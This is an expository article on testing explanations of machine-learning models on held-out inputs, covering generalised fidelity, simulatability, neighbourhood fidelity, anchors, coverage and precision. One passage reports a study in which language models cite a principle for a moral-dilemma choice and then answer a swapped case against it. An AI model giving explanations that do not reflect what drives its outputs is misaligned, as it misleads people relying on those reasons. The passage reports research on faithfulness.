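# How well explanations predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs: generalised fidelity, coverage and human precision

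## Why test an explanation on inputs it was not written for?

In machine learning, an explanation is a formula, a rule, a picture or a few sentences meant to show a person why a model produced a particular output. People need explanations because modern models are so large. A deep neural network computes its output from millions of numbers set during training, and an engineer who reads them learns almost nothing about why the network turned down one loan application and approved another. A black-box model is one that people treat purely as a function f. They can give it an input x and observe the output f(x), but they do not look inside.

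The number of ways to produce and grade explanations has grown. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, collected 362 publications that introduce or use automatic measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. Some of these measures, and many experiments with people, are based on the idea that an explanation that captures why a model gave one output should help someone predict what the model does with the next input.

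How well an explanation should hold on new inputs depends on its scope. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish global explanations, which describe the patterns a model follows in general, from local ones, which explain a single decision, such as one rejected loan application. A global explanation of a bank's model should hold for every applicant, while a local one covers one applicant and perhaps people much like her, often with no indication of how similar they must be.

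### Three forms of explanation

A surrogate is a simple model that stands in for the black-box model f, either near one input or everywhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, a widely used method for building one, in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of the input to be explained, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a photograph. It runs f on every copy and gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original. Then it fits a linear formula g with only a few terms, chosen to keep the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², small, where z runs over the copies and π(z) is the weight. The reader gets a short list of features with positive or negative numbers beside them. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses flu, and the list shows that sneezing and headache count towards the diagnosis and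 the absence of fatigue counts against it.

The same three researchers also proposed explaining a single output with an if-then rule, which they call an anchor. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives an example from a model that predicts incomes. If a person's education stopped at high school or earlier, the model almost always predicts an income of 50,000 dollars or less, whatever the rest of the record contains. The advantage of a rule over a linear formula is that anyone can check whether a new person meets its condition, whereas a list of weights doesn't show where the formula stops working.

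The third form of explanation is free text, in which the model answers a question and adds a few sentences about its reasons. This has become the most common form for language models.

### Why a perfect fit on one input is too little

The obvious check on an explanation is whether it matches the model on the input it explains. This agreement is called instance fidelity, and the corresponding error is instance infidelity. For numerical outputs, *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022) measures the error as the absolute difference between the model's output and the explanation's prediction, averaged over the test inputs.

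Suppose a bank's model gives each applicant an approval score between 0 and 1. Applicant A earns 30,000 a year, owes 12,000, and gets 0.35. Applicant B owes the same but earns 36,000, and gets 0.50. Here are three surrogates for A's score, with income and debt in thousands:

| Surrogate built for A | Prediction for A | Error on A | Prediction for B | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 + 0.02 × income − 0.0125 × debt | 0.35 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
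| 0.95 − 0.02 × income | 0.35 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.35 for everybody | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

All three have perfect instance fidelity, including the one that has the effect of income backwards. Only applicant B separates them.

The bottom row is the purest case. Its equivalent for a model with yes-or-no outputs is the statement "the output here is 1", which fits the explained input perfectly but predicts nothing about any other. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call this the tautological explanation and note that it meets many of the published criteria for a good one: it depends on the model, is specific to the input, and is not made up. Similarly, a rule with enough conditions will apply only to the explained example, which makes it perfectly precise "yet useless", as Ribeiro and colleagues put it.

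Günther and colleagues state the complaint precisely. They start with all the functions that f might be, given what one knows about it. Seeing the output f(x₀) on the explained input x₀ rules out every function with a different output there. An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one more function, which the tautology does not. By their stricter standard, an explanation is informative only if the remaining functions form a less complex set, measured by how well the set can fit random labels (Rademacher complexity).

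Many respectable explanations do not help people predict a model's behaviour on unseen inputs. Suppose someone learns the exact slope of a model f at an input x₀ and otherwise knows only that f is differentiable, with outputs between −1 and 1. She has learned nothing useful about f anywhere else, because changing such a function only in a tiny region around x₀ can give it any slope there without affecting its values at the other sample points.

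This result concerns what a person can deduce when she knows almost nothing about the model in advance. Günther and colleagues also prove that slopes become informative once she knows that f neither climbs nor curves too steeply. Whether a particular bank's model meets this condition is an empirical question, and the direct way to answer it is to test the model's explanations on other inputs.

Failures of free-text explanations can be harder to notice, because the explanations sound general. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 a driving dilemma in which going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures, since the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The principle fitted the first answer,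 but anyone who used it to predict the second would have been wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

People apply an explanation to other cases, even when it was written to explain only one decision. If the bank tells the applicant that her debt was too high, she will assume that a smaller debt would have helped, and she may pay some of it off and apply again. Her second application is a new input. So is the file of the similar applicant who got the loan, which she might cite in contesting the decision. Günther and colleagues have this kind of use in mind when they cite Article 86 of the EU's AI Act as an example of a legal right to an explanation. They find it hard to imagine that current local methods could count as appropriate under it. Courts may be more lenient, but the applicant would still be relying on the explanation when she reapplied.

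Another argument comes from psychology. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, cite research, most of it by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo and her co-authors, for the view that explanations exist to support learning and generalisation. On this view, a good explanation helps a person find a rule that applies to cases she has not seen, and an explanation that does not help with new cases has failed even if it is entirely accurate. Using a theory of human learning as a standard for software is a choice, and an auditor may also want other things from an explanation, but this standard fits what the loan applicant needs.

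### Forecasting the model's output

A held-out input is one that was not used to build the explanation being tested. For surrogates, a computer can run the whole test by applying the formula built for A to B and comparing the result with f's output. The right-hand column of the table does this for one neighbour. Repeating it over many inputs gives generalised fidelity, which *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) computes by pairing each test input with the nearest input that already has an explanation. The choice of test inputs still matters. According to *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), a surrogate can have a low average error over a whole neighbourhood and still be wrong in the part defined by its selected features, which is where a reader would apply it.

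A free-text explanation has no formula to apply to a new input, so somebody has to read it and work out what it implies for that case. The test then measures simulatability, which is how accurately an observer can forecast a model's outputs. Simulatability differs from faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what actually produced the output, although some researchers use simulatability as evidence of faithfulness.

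Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed two exercises of this kind. In one, forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. For example, a volunteer might read that the bank's model favours high incomes and penalises debt, then predict whether it will approve an application with an income of 36,000 and a debt of 12,000.

In counterfactual simulation, the person also knows what the model did with the original input. Doshi-Velez and Kim first defined the task as naming a change that would produce a different output, such as the amount of debt a refused applicant would have to clear. They allowed for "related variants", and one of these, in which researchers edit the input and people predict the result, has since become the usual form. Hase and Bansal (2020) used it in *Evaluating Explainable AI* because it is easier to run at scale than asking people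 to come up with edits. In the loan case, the volunteer learns that the model refused an applicant who earns 30,000 and owes 12,000, reads the explanation of that refusal, and predicts what the model would do if she owed only 4,000.

In forward simulation, where people forecast a model's output, an explanation of the test input itself may reveal the answer. A LIME explanation, for instance, can display the surrogate's predicted probability. Hase and Bansal found three earlier studies that had used the same data points for explaining and for testing. In their own forward test, people studied 16 examples with explanations, then forecast the output on different inputs without being able to look back at the examples, and they had to answer every question. When people may skip inputs they feel unsure about, the natural score is human precision, the share of correct forecasts among those they chose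 to make.

A forecast is correct when it matches the model's output, "regardless of the true output" (Doshi-Velez and Kim). The two can differ sharply. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The correct forecast for a husky in snow is therefore "wolf", even though the true answer is "husky". Someone who can tell huskies from wolves but has never seen the classifier's predictions would forecast "husky" and be wrong.

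If a model is right on 90% of inputs, a person who knows the subject but nothing about the model can predict 90% of its outputs by giving the true answer every time. A high score therefore doesn't show that the person understands the model. To address this, Hase and Bansal balanced their test inputs by whether the model had been right. Colin and colleagues did the same in their version of the husky experiment, where the classifier had got half of the examples wrong, so always giving the true answer would score about 50%.

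### The comparison without explanations

Even with balancing, people can do better than guessing because they also learn from watching the model. Hase and Bansal's participants, students with some training in computing or statistics, chose between two possible outputs. Before seeing any explanations, they predicted correctly about 70% of the time in the forward test and 63% in the counterfactual test. Forward-test accuracy of 70% with explanations would therefore be no improvement, even though it might sound respectable if reported alone.

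A forecasting score needs a no-explanation baseline, which is the accuracy of comparable forecasts made from the same information without the explanation. Hase and Bansal measured the baseline on the same people, who forecast once after seeing plain examples and again after seeing those examples with explanations. Colin and colleagues object that everyone then sees the explanations after practising, so some of the improvement may be due to practice. They instead assigned separate groups to the two conditions, which required more participants (1,150 across their experiments).

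Practice effects largely disappear when the forecaster is a program that starts afresh on every question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests such a forecaster in two phases. The forecaster first receives the original input, the model's answer and the changed question, and then receives the same material plus the explanation, so any systematic change in accuracy comes from the explanation.

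Researchers compare accuracy with and without explanations in different ways, which affects how large an improvement looks. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79% on one task and from 90% to 93% on another. The differences are 9 points and 3 points. Colin and colleagues divide the accuracy with explanations by the accuracy without them, which gives about 1.13 and 1.03. Mayne and colleagues divide the difference by the error rate without explanations to get the share of errors removed, which is 30% on both tasks. This adjustment matters most when the baseline accuracy is high. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) notes that a difference near zero may only mean that forecasters were already accurate, while a negative one means that the explanations misled them.

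*Would this change your answer?* (2026), a study of language models' odd behaviours and mistakes on open-ended prompts, shows why the baseline matters. Five simulators, language models that forecast in place of a person, predicted how two Qwen models would respond to altered versions of a prompt. Each did so once from the transcript alone and once from the transcript and the Qwen model's own explanation. Before the Qwen models were specially trained to explain themselves, neither model's explanations improved the forecasts. Without the transcript-only runs, every correct forecast would have seemed to be evidence that the explanations helped.

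## How is generalised fidelity computed, and what does it reveal?

To compute generalised fidelity, a tester must first decide which surrogate to apply to a new input, since every explained input has a formula of its own. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* borrows the formula of the nearest explained input, in four steps:

1. Split the data. In the paper's benchmarks, three quarters of the examples serve to train the black-box model f and to build explanations, and the remaining quarter is for testing.
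2. Build a linear explanation for each training example by running f on altered copies of it, as LIME does.
3. For each test example, find the nearest training example by Euclidean distance (the straight-line distance when each feature is a coordinate), and put the test example into that neighbour's formula.
4. Compare these predictions with f's real outputs on all the test examples by computing R².

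R² is 1 − Σ(f(x) − p(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)², where p(x) is the borrowed prediction for x and m is the average of f's outputs on the test set. It equals 1 if every prediction is exact, 0 if every prediction is simply m, and is negative if the predictions are worse than that. Borrowing from the nearest neighbour makes sense for LIME because it fits each formula to be accurate near its own training example.

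The paper uses this score to judge MAME, its method for replacing many explanations with a few. MAME starts with one LIME formula per training example. It then penalises differences between the formulas and raises the penalty step by step, so that they merge into ever larger groups until practically a single formula covers the whole dataset. From the score at each stage, a user can see how much accuracy she loses by reading four formulas instead of a thousand.

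The researchers compared MAME with two simpler ways of getting a short list. Two Step groups LIME's formulas after LIME has fitted them, and SP-LIME picks a few representative ones. The five datasets ranged from the fuel consumption of 392 cars to 5,871 airline enquiries. When f was a small neural network and the list was short, MAME had the highest R² on the four classification datasets and tied with Two Step on the car dataset. When f was a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, MAME still had the highest R² on two datasets with many categorical features, but results on the others were mixed. These results come from one random split of each dataset, so small gaps between the methods may be due to chance.

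The R² values were also much higher for the forests than for the networks, whichever method produced the explanations. The researchers suggest that straight-line formulas approximate a network's outputs less well than a forest's. A low score may therefore be due as much to a model that is hard to summarise as to a poor explanation method.

### The error formulas

Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, measure the average error instead of R². Write gₐ for the explanation built at input a. Over n test inputs, their two measures are:

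Infidelity = (1/n) Σₓ |f(x) − gₓ(x)|

Generalised infidelity = (1/n) Σₓ (1/k) Σₐ |f(x) − gₐ(x)|, where a runs over the k nearest neighbours of x

The first is the familiar instance infidelity. The second tests each explanation on the inputs nearby.

Take f(x) = x², and suppose that the only explained inputs are 1 and 3. One explanation method gives the tangent line at each of them, which is 2x − 1 at the input 1 and 6x − 9 at the input 3. Another gives a constant, the value of f at the explained input, which is 1 or 9. Both methods have zero infidelity. Now test them at 1.5 and 2.4, with k = 1:

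| Test input | f(x) | Nearest explained input | Tangent predicts | Error | Constant predicts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2.4 | 5.76 | 3 | 5.40 | 0.36 | 9 | 3.24 |
| Mean | | | | 0.305 | | 2.245 |

The tangents' generalised infidelity is about a seventh of the constants'. The tangents have an R² of 0.97. The constants have an R² of −0.96, which means they predict f less accurately than its average output would.

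The tangent's error here is the square of the distance to the explained input (0.5² and 0.6²). In general, if a function's second derivative never exceeds M in size, the tangent's error at distance d is at most Md²/2. For x², M is 2. Someone who knows M can work out how far to trust a tangent, and this is the kind of prior knowledge that makes slopes informative in the theory of Günther and colleagues. For most black-box models nobody knows M, and generalised infidelity estimates the errors from data instead.

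### Explanations that fit one input and fail on the next

Dhurandhar and colleagues used the measure to test their own method, LINEX. It draws two samples of inputs around the one to be explained and in effect fits a linear formula to each. If a feature's weights have opposite signs in the two formulas, LINEX sets the weight to zero. Otherwise it keeps the smaller one. In one demonstration on an artificial function, one feature had weights of −0.033 and 0.084 in the two samples, so LINEX dropped it. Pooling the samples would have given the feature a weight of 0.029, which is wrong for inputs that move in the direction where the function falls.

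Among its rivals were MeLIME, a version of LIME that trains a generator to make realistic altered copies, and SHAP, which divides the model's output among the features so that their contributions add up to it. The models classified irises by four measurements, small grey pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Each cell gives infidelity, then generalised infidelity:

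| Dataset | LIME | MeLIME | LINEX with realistic copies | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.015 / 0.132 | 0.008 / 0.049 | 0.009 / 0.029 | 0.007 / 0.197 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.162 / none | 0.001 / 0.277 | 0.100 / 0.304 | 0.000 / 1.962 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.191 / none | 0.100 / 0.412 | 0.090 / 0.279 | 0.003 / 1.376 |

On Fashion-MNIST, MeLIME reproduces the model's output on the explained picture almost perfectly, but its average error on neighbouring pictures, called generalised infidelity, is 0.277. LINEX's error is a hundred times MeLIME's on the explained picture but only about a tenth higher on the neighbours. Dhurandhar and colleagues suspect that MeLIME overfits, matching details of one picture that don't carry over to others. They may be right, but MeLIME still has the lower generalised infidelity on this dataset. On CIFAR-10, LINEX has the lower error on both measures.

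In all three rows, SHAP ranks first by infidelity but last by generalised infidelity. Its infidelity is near zero by definition, because its contributions add up to the model's output. SHAP is also not meant as a formula for other inputs, so the researchers had to convert its values into weights to run the test, and they call it an unnatural fit for the comparison. But on MEPS, a survey of patients' use of health care, SHAP's generalised infidelity was 0.091, and only one method did better.

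Because the outputs in the table are probabilities, guessing 0.5 every time, without using the explanations, would never be off by more than 0.5. SHAP's errors of 1.962 and 1.376 are far larger because its borrowed formulas often predict values below 0 or above 1. Even MeLIME's error of 0.412 on CIFAR-10 is not much better than that limit, and a better-informed constant guess might well beat it. The table compares the methods only with each other, so it doesn't show whether even the best one is useful.

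The problem is plainer in *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, which applies the measure to models that take two inputs and return a distance between them. The paper proposes two formulas, both built from squared differences between the two inputs' features. FbDiag weights each squared difference separately, and FbFull also takes account of combinations of features. The paper compares them with LIME, which treats the pair as one long input, and with JSLIME, which multiplies the features of one input by those of the other and puts no constraint on the weights. The datasets are pairs of irises, pairs of patients from MEPS, and pairs of sentences (STS). Again, each cell gives infidelity, then generalised infidelity:

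| Dataset | FbFull | FbDiag | LIME | JSLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 0.100 / 0.676 | 0.187 / 0.922 | 0.122 / 1.093 | 0.026 / 1.208 |
| MEPS | 0.027 / 0.178 | 0.102 / 0.140 | 0.164 / 0.192 | 0.016 / 0.150 |
| STS | 0.001 / 0.245 | 0.077 / 0.257 | 0.169 / 0.462 | 0.000 / 0.321 |

JSLIME has the lowest infidelity on every dataset. However, it has the highest generalised infidelity on the iris dataset, and on the sentence dataset its error rises from zero to 0.321 when measured by generalised infidelity. The researchers attribute this to its unconstrained weights, which let it fit a single pair too closely. On MEPS, JSLIME is a close second-best on generalised infidelity, so unconstrained weights do not always lead to poor generalisation.

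These models' outputs also lie between 0 and 1, so a guess of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. On the iris dataset, all four methods have a generalised infidelity above 0.5. Guessing 0.5 every time would therefore be more accurate than applying a neighbour's explanation, even one from the best-ranked method. Clipping predictions to the range 0 to 1 would reduce the errors. Reporting only how the methods rank would hide the fact that all four predicted poorly.

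### Stable explanations can still predict badly

Dhurandhar and colleagues also measure coefficient inconsistency, the average difference between the weights in an explanation and the weights in its neighbours' explanations. Stability matters to applicants, who could reasonably complain if a bank told one of them to raise her income and a nearly identical applicant to lower his. But stable explanations can be inaccurate. In the x² example, the tangents have slopes of 2 and 6, so their inconsistency is 4. The constants both have slope 0, so their inconsistency is 0, although their predictions are much worse than the tangents'.

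The results were similar for a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. MeLIME and LINEX both had an inconsistency that rounded to 0.000, but their generalised infidelities were 0.391 and 0.361.

An explanation that experts find sensible may also predict badly. When Dhurandhar and colleagues applied LINEX to a financial institution's fraud detector, the institution's experts found that the explanations made sense in 913 of 1,000 cases, especially the signs of the weights. This is evidence that the explanations match the experts' judgement, but testing whether they predict the detector's behaviour on a new invoice requires comparing them with the detector's output.

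### How the choice of neighbours changes the score

There is no standard version of the test, so two papers can report "generalised infidelity" and mean rather different things.

Generalised fidelity can vary with the distance measure used. Suppose the bank has explained its decisions on applicant A, who earns 30,000 and owes 12,000, and on applicant D, who earns 31,000 and owes 40,000. A new applicant earns 31,000 and owes 13,000. With both amounts in thousands, she is 1.4 units from A and 27 from D, so she gets A's formula. If the file records income in single units and debt in thousands, she is about 1,000 units from A and still 27 from D, so she gets D's formula, even though he owes three times as much as she does. Putting all features on a common scale prevents this, but it doesn't settle whether a difference in income should count as much as a difference in debt. *Model Agnostic Multilevel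 Explanations* uses Euclidean distance, whereas the similarity-learner experiments use the sum of the differences for irises and patients, and an angle between word vectors for sentences.

The number of neighbours also affects the measured error. In the x² example, averaging over both explained inputs instead of taking the nearer one raises the tangents' error from 0.305 to 1.205, because each tangent is now also used to predict a point far from where it touches the curve. Dhurandhar and colleagues used three neighbours for the irises, five for the film reviews and ten for everything else.

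The density of the explained inputs has a similar effect. Suppose someone explained x² at every hundredth between 1 and 3. Every test input in that range would be within 0.005 of an explained one, so even the constant explanations would be off by at most 0.03. That is a tenth of the tangents' error in the table, even though a constant doesn't show how f changes. Density may also partly account for the similarity-learner results. The researchers explained 10,000 test pairs of patients per round but only 435 pairs of irises, and they suggest that the larger number made it easier to find a good neighbour for the patients. Scores are comparable only between methods tested on the same explained inputs, and it helps to include the constant explanation as one of the methods.

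Testers must also decide whether to take the neighbours from the training data or the test data. Dhurandhar and colleagues use the test data. This is harmless for LIME, which fits its formulas to artificial copies and never sees the other test inputs. It could matter for MAPLE, which fits each formula to real examples similar to the one being explained. The paper's main text describes taking these examples from the training set, but its appendix describes taking them from the test set for the irises. If the appendix is right, the researchers may have tested a neighbour's formula on a flower used to fit it. With 30 flowers in the test set and ten examples per formula, this would have happened often. MAPLE's generalised infidelity of 0.038 on the irises would then be too low, as would the 0.020 of the LINEX version that uses the same examples.

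### Pictures and sentences

A formula borrowed from one input's explanation can be applied to another input only if both have the same features. Loan applications all have an income and a debt, but LIME's weights for a photograph usually belong to patches of it. Patch 7 might be a dog's ear in one photograph and a piece of sky in the next, so its weight has no meaning outside its own picture. Generalised infidelity is therefore undefined for LIME on images, which is why the table above has no value for it. This test can't check the patch-based explanations that LIME is known for.

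MeLIME and the realistic version of LINEX avoid this problem by giving weights to individual pixels, which exist in every picture of the same size. That is reasonable for Fashion-MNIST, where the clothes all sit in the middle of the frame. In CIFAR-10 the animals and vehicles can be anywhere, so a weight computed for a dog's ear in one picture may be applied to the sky in another. Dhurandhar and colleagues drop one of their other measures for CIFAR-10 because the pictures are not aligned, but they keep generalised infidelity. Some of the error of 0.412 may therefore come from the mismatch between pictures. When the nearest picture belongs to another class, one explanation may be about the probability of "dog" and the other about that of "bird", and the formula doesn't specify which probability to compare.

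Sentences have a milder form of this problem. An explanation of one pair of sentences has weights only for the words in that pair, so it has no weight for a new word. This may partly explain why methods that were nearly exact on the explained sentences did so much worse on their neighbours.

### R², correlation and absolute error

Absolute error is easy to read because it is in the units of the model's output, but it is hard to judge whether a given error is small. Suppose a model gives two test inputs the scores 0.90 and 0.94, and an explanation's predictions are off by 0.02 on each. The mean error of 0.02 looks excellent, but R² is exactly 0 because predicting 0.92 for both inputs would have done just as well. R² compares the explanation's errors with those of a constant guess. But it squares the errors, so a few very inaccurate predictions can dominate it, and it gives little indication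 of how far off a typical prediction is.

The similarity-learner paper also reports Pearson's correlation, which shows whether the predictions rise and fall with the model's outputs. A formula that is always 0.3 too high still has a correlation of 1. The two measures can disagree about which explanation is better. On the irises, FbFull has the lower generalised infidelity, while FbDiag has the slightly higher correlation (0.382 against 0.344, a gap well within the margin of error). The starkest contrast in the paper is on the sentences, where JSLIME's predictions correlate with the model's outputs at 1.000 on the explained pairs but at 0.063 when its explanations are reused for neighbouring pairs. A formula that is consistently too high is good enough for an applicant who only wants to know whether less debt would raise her score, but not if she needs to know whether her score would pass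 a bank's fixed threshold for approval.

### Neighbourhood fidelity and its mirror image

LIME fits its formulas to artificial copies of an input, whereas the tests above use real ones. Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020), in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, define a measure for each. Despite their names, both are squared errors, so lower is better. Here E stands for an average, and D for the distribution from which real inputs come:

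Neighbourhood fidelity = E over a from D, then over x near a, of (f(x) − gₐ(x))²

Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity = E over x from D, then over a near x, of (f(x) − gₐ(x))²

Neighbourhood fidelity takes the explanation of a real input a and tests it on points x scattered around a. The mirrored version takes a real test input x and tests the explanations of points a scattered around x. For the tangents to x², the two measures give the same result if the scatter is the same, because the error depends only on the distance between a and x.

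Neighbourhood fidelity and mirrored neighbourhood fidelity differ when the scattered points include inputs that never occur. Scattering points around an applicant who earns 30,000 may well produce one who earns 5,000 and owes 400,000. The bank's model was not trained on anyone like that, so its output there could be almost anything. A method that minimises neighbourhood error will partly fit such outputs, which makes it less accurate for real applicants. Mirrored neighbourhood fidelity counts errors only on real inputs, and Li and colleagues recommend it for understanding how a model behaves on the task it was trained for.

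Generalised infidelity has the same form as the mirrored measure, but it uses the absolute error instead of the squared error, a finite test set instead of the distribution D, and the k nearest data points as the inputs "near x". Its explained inputs a are also real data points, whereas Li and colleagues may draw them from a bell curve around x.

The results for LINEX support the concern about unrealistic copies. On the iris data, moving from random copies to realistic ones cut LINEX's generalised infidelity from 0.052 to 0.029. MeLIME, which also uses realistic copies, scored 0.049, compared with 0.132 for LIME. Training the generator of realistic copies for Fashion-MNIST can take up to an hour on a graphics processor. The generators also work badly on categorical data, so the researchers did not use them on the patient data. LINEX came close to MeLIME on the iris data even with random copies,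 which need no generator.

### What the bounds guarantee

Li and colleagues ask when explanations that fit the available data will also fit new data. This is easy to answer for LIME if the new data are further artificial copies, because LIME can generate any number of them and use f to compute their outputs. It is harder for methods such as MAPLE, which build every explanation from the same limited set of real examples and can overfit it.

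Their theorem covers this case. Take m examples that were not used to train f. With high probability, every way of assigning simple formulas to inputs satisfies

error on new inputs ≤ error on the m examples + C × ρ × R × ln m,

where both errors are mirrored neighbourhood fidelity and C is a constant. R is the Rademacher complexity of the simple formulas (their ability to fit random labels), which usually shrinks like 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap. It is 1 if all inputs share one neighbourhood, and √m if no two neighbourhoods overlap.

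With 10,000 examples, R is around 0.01. If the neighbourhoods coincide, ρ × R is also around 0.01, and the explanations should do nearly as well on new inputs as on old ones. If the neighbourhoods are all separate, ρ is 100 and ρ × R is around 1, which makes the bound useless. Collecting more examples doesn't help, because ρ × R stays the same. These figures leave out the constant and the logarithm, so the real bound is looser.

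Wide neighbourhoods overlap and make ρ small, but a straight line fits them less well than narrow ones, which reveal little about other examples. Li and colleagues looked for widths that balance the two, using neural networks trained on several small regression datasets. At some widths, ρ grew only like m to the power 0.2, which is about 6 for 10,000 examples, without the errors becoming too large. As the neighbourhoods widened, the error on the examples used for fitting always rose. The error on new examples fell over part of the range, and the gap between the two errors narrowed on most datasets. Tuning a method to fit its own examples as closely as possible will therefore tend to produce neighbourhoods that are too narrow.

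The guarantee has conditions that matter in practice:

- The new inputs must come from the same distribution as the m examples. If a recession changes who applies for loans, the bound no longer holds.
- f and the neighbourhoods must be fixed in advance, using other data. If the same examples also served to train f, the bound gains a term for the complexity of f's whole class of models, which could be very large for a neural network.
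- The bound concerns the average over all explanations. One applicant's explanation may be far worse than the average.
- With many features, as in images, neighbourhoods of practical size hardly overlap, and the bound becomes trivial.

The theorem also does not guarantee that the error on the m examples is small. MAPLE minimises an error based on ordinary neighbourhood fidelity, and Li and colleagues can only argue that this also keeps the mirrored error low. However, they derive a method that minimises the mirrored error directly by fitting each formula to the real examples, with more weight on nearby ones, and they used this method in their experiments.

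A companion theorem bounds the error of f itself. The model's error on new data is at most a multiple of its error on the training data, plus terms for the mirrored error of its explanations and the overlap of the neighbourhoods. Roughly, a model that simple formulas can approximate over wide neighbourhoods has a better guarantee of accuracy. This links explainability to performance in theory, but a model that is easy to explain may still be inaccurate, because its error on the training data may be large.

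### Changing the model instead of the explanation

Developers can try to train models that are easier to explain. ExpO, a training procedure by Gregory Plumb and co-workers, penalises a network for poor neighbourhood fidelity, so that simple local formulas can match its behaviour better. Li and colleagues found that networks trained with ExpO also had lower mirrored error on every dataset they tried, even though the penalty uses artificial points and mirrored error uses real ones.

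A bank could therefore improve its generalised fidelity without changing its explanation method. Its applicants would benefit, because the formulas they receive would hold for more of the changes they might make. But this also makes explanation methods harder to compare. High fidelity is easier to achieve on a random forest or an ExPO-trained network than on an ordinary network, so two methods' scores can show which method is better only if both have explained the same model.

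## What do coverage and precision say about a rule?

The condition of an if-then rule determines which inputs the rule applies to. Coverage is the share of inputs that meet the condition, and precision is the share of those inputs on which the black-box model f gives the output that the rule predicts. A linear formula has no such condition, so someone testing it on new inputs has to decide which ones it should apply to, and the score depends on that decision.

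Write A(z) = 1 if input z meets the condition of rule A and 0 if it doesn't, and y for the output that the rule predicts. Over n held-out inputs,

Coverage = (1/n) Σ A(z)

Precision = Σ A(z)·[f(z) = y] / Σ A(z)

where [f(z) = y] is 1 when f outputs y and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a bank explains a refusal with the rule "if income is below 25,000 and debt is above 10,000, the model refuses". Of 1,000 held-out loan applications, 120 meet both conditions, and the model refuses 114 of them. Coverage is 120/1,000 = 12% and precision is 114/120 = 95%. The precision estimate uses only 120 applications, so its 95% confidence interval is about 90 to 98%. Narrow rules are harder to check because they match fewer applications. If a rule matched 12 applications and the model refused them all, precision would be 100%, but the lower end of its interval would be about 76%.

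The rule makes no prediction for the other 880 applications, so it doesn't imply that the model approves them. If an applicant pays her debt down to 9,000, the rule no longer covers her, but the model may still refuse her for some other reason.

Precision should also be compared with a baseline. If the model refuses 60% of all applicants, the rule "always refuse" has a precision of 60%, and the bank's rule improves on that by 35 points. If the model refuses 95% of all applicants, the bank's rule's conditions on income and debt add nothing to its precision.

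In much of machine learning, precision means agreement with the true answer rather than with the model's output. For example, Takemura and Inoue (2024), in *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods*, compute it from the true labels when they select rules. If 90 of the 120 matching applicants would really have defaulted, the bank's rule would have a precision of 75% by this definition, but the relevant figure for predicting the model would still be 95%.

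### How Anchors searches for a rule

The best-known program for finding such rules is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, developed from their 2016 proposal. Given an input x, it looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that x meets and that satisfy

P(precision ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The researchers set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05, so the program should be 95% sure that the rule's precision is at least 95%. It can't try every rule. A record with 14 fields allows 2¹⁴ = 16,384 of them, even if a rule can only fix a field at its present value or leave it free. Anchors therefore builds rules up one condition at a time:

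1. Start with the empty rule, which every input meets.
2. Form candidates by adding one condition that is true of x, such as "income is below 25,000" or "rents a home".
3. Estimate each candidate's precision. To do this, make altered copies of x that still meet the candidate's conditions, run f on them, and count how often the output stays the same.
4. Keep the ten most precise candidates and extend each of them by another condition.
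5. Whenever a candidate passes the precision test, compare its coverage with that of the best rule so far. Drop any candidate that already covers less, because further conditions can only shrink its coverage.

The search stops when no candidates remain. It always finds something, since a rule that fixes every feature of x passes the test.

Step 3 takes most of the time because every altered copy requires a run of the model. To save runs, Anchors uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. In its simplest form, the algorithm repeatedly draws copies for only two candidates, the one with the highest estimated precision and whichever of the others has the highest upper limit, so weak candidates use few runs. It stops once the second candidate's upper limit is no more than 0.1 above the first's lower limit. If the first candidate's interval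 still includes 0.95, Anchors draws more copies until the whole interval is above or below 0.95.

### Altered copies and real inputs

The guarantee applies to the altered copies, which come from a perturbation distribution that the designer chooses. For tables, Anchors takes rows from a dataset and overwrites the fields in the rule. For sentences, it swaps words outside the rule for similar words with the same part of speech. For photographs, it keeps the patches in the rule and pastes another picture over the rest.

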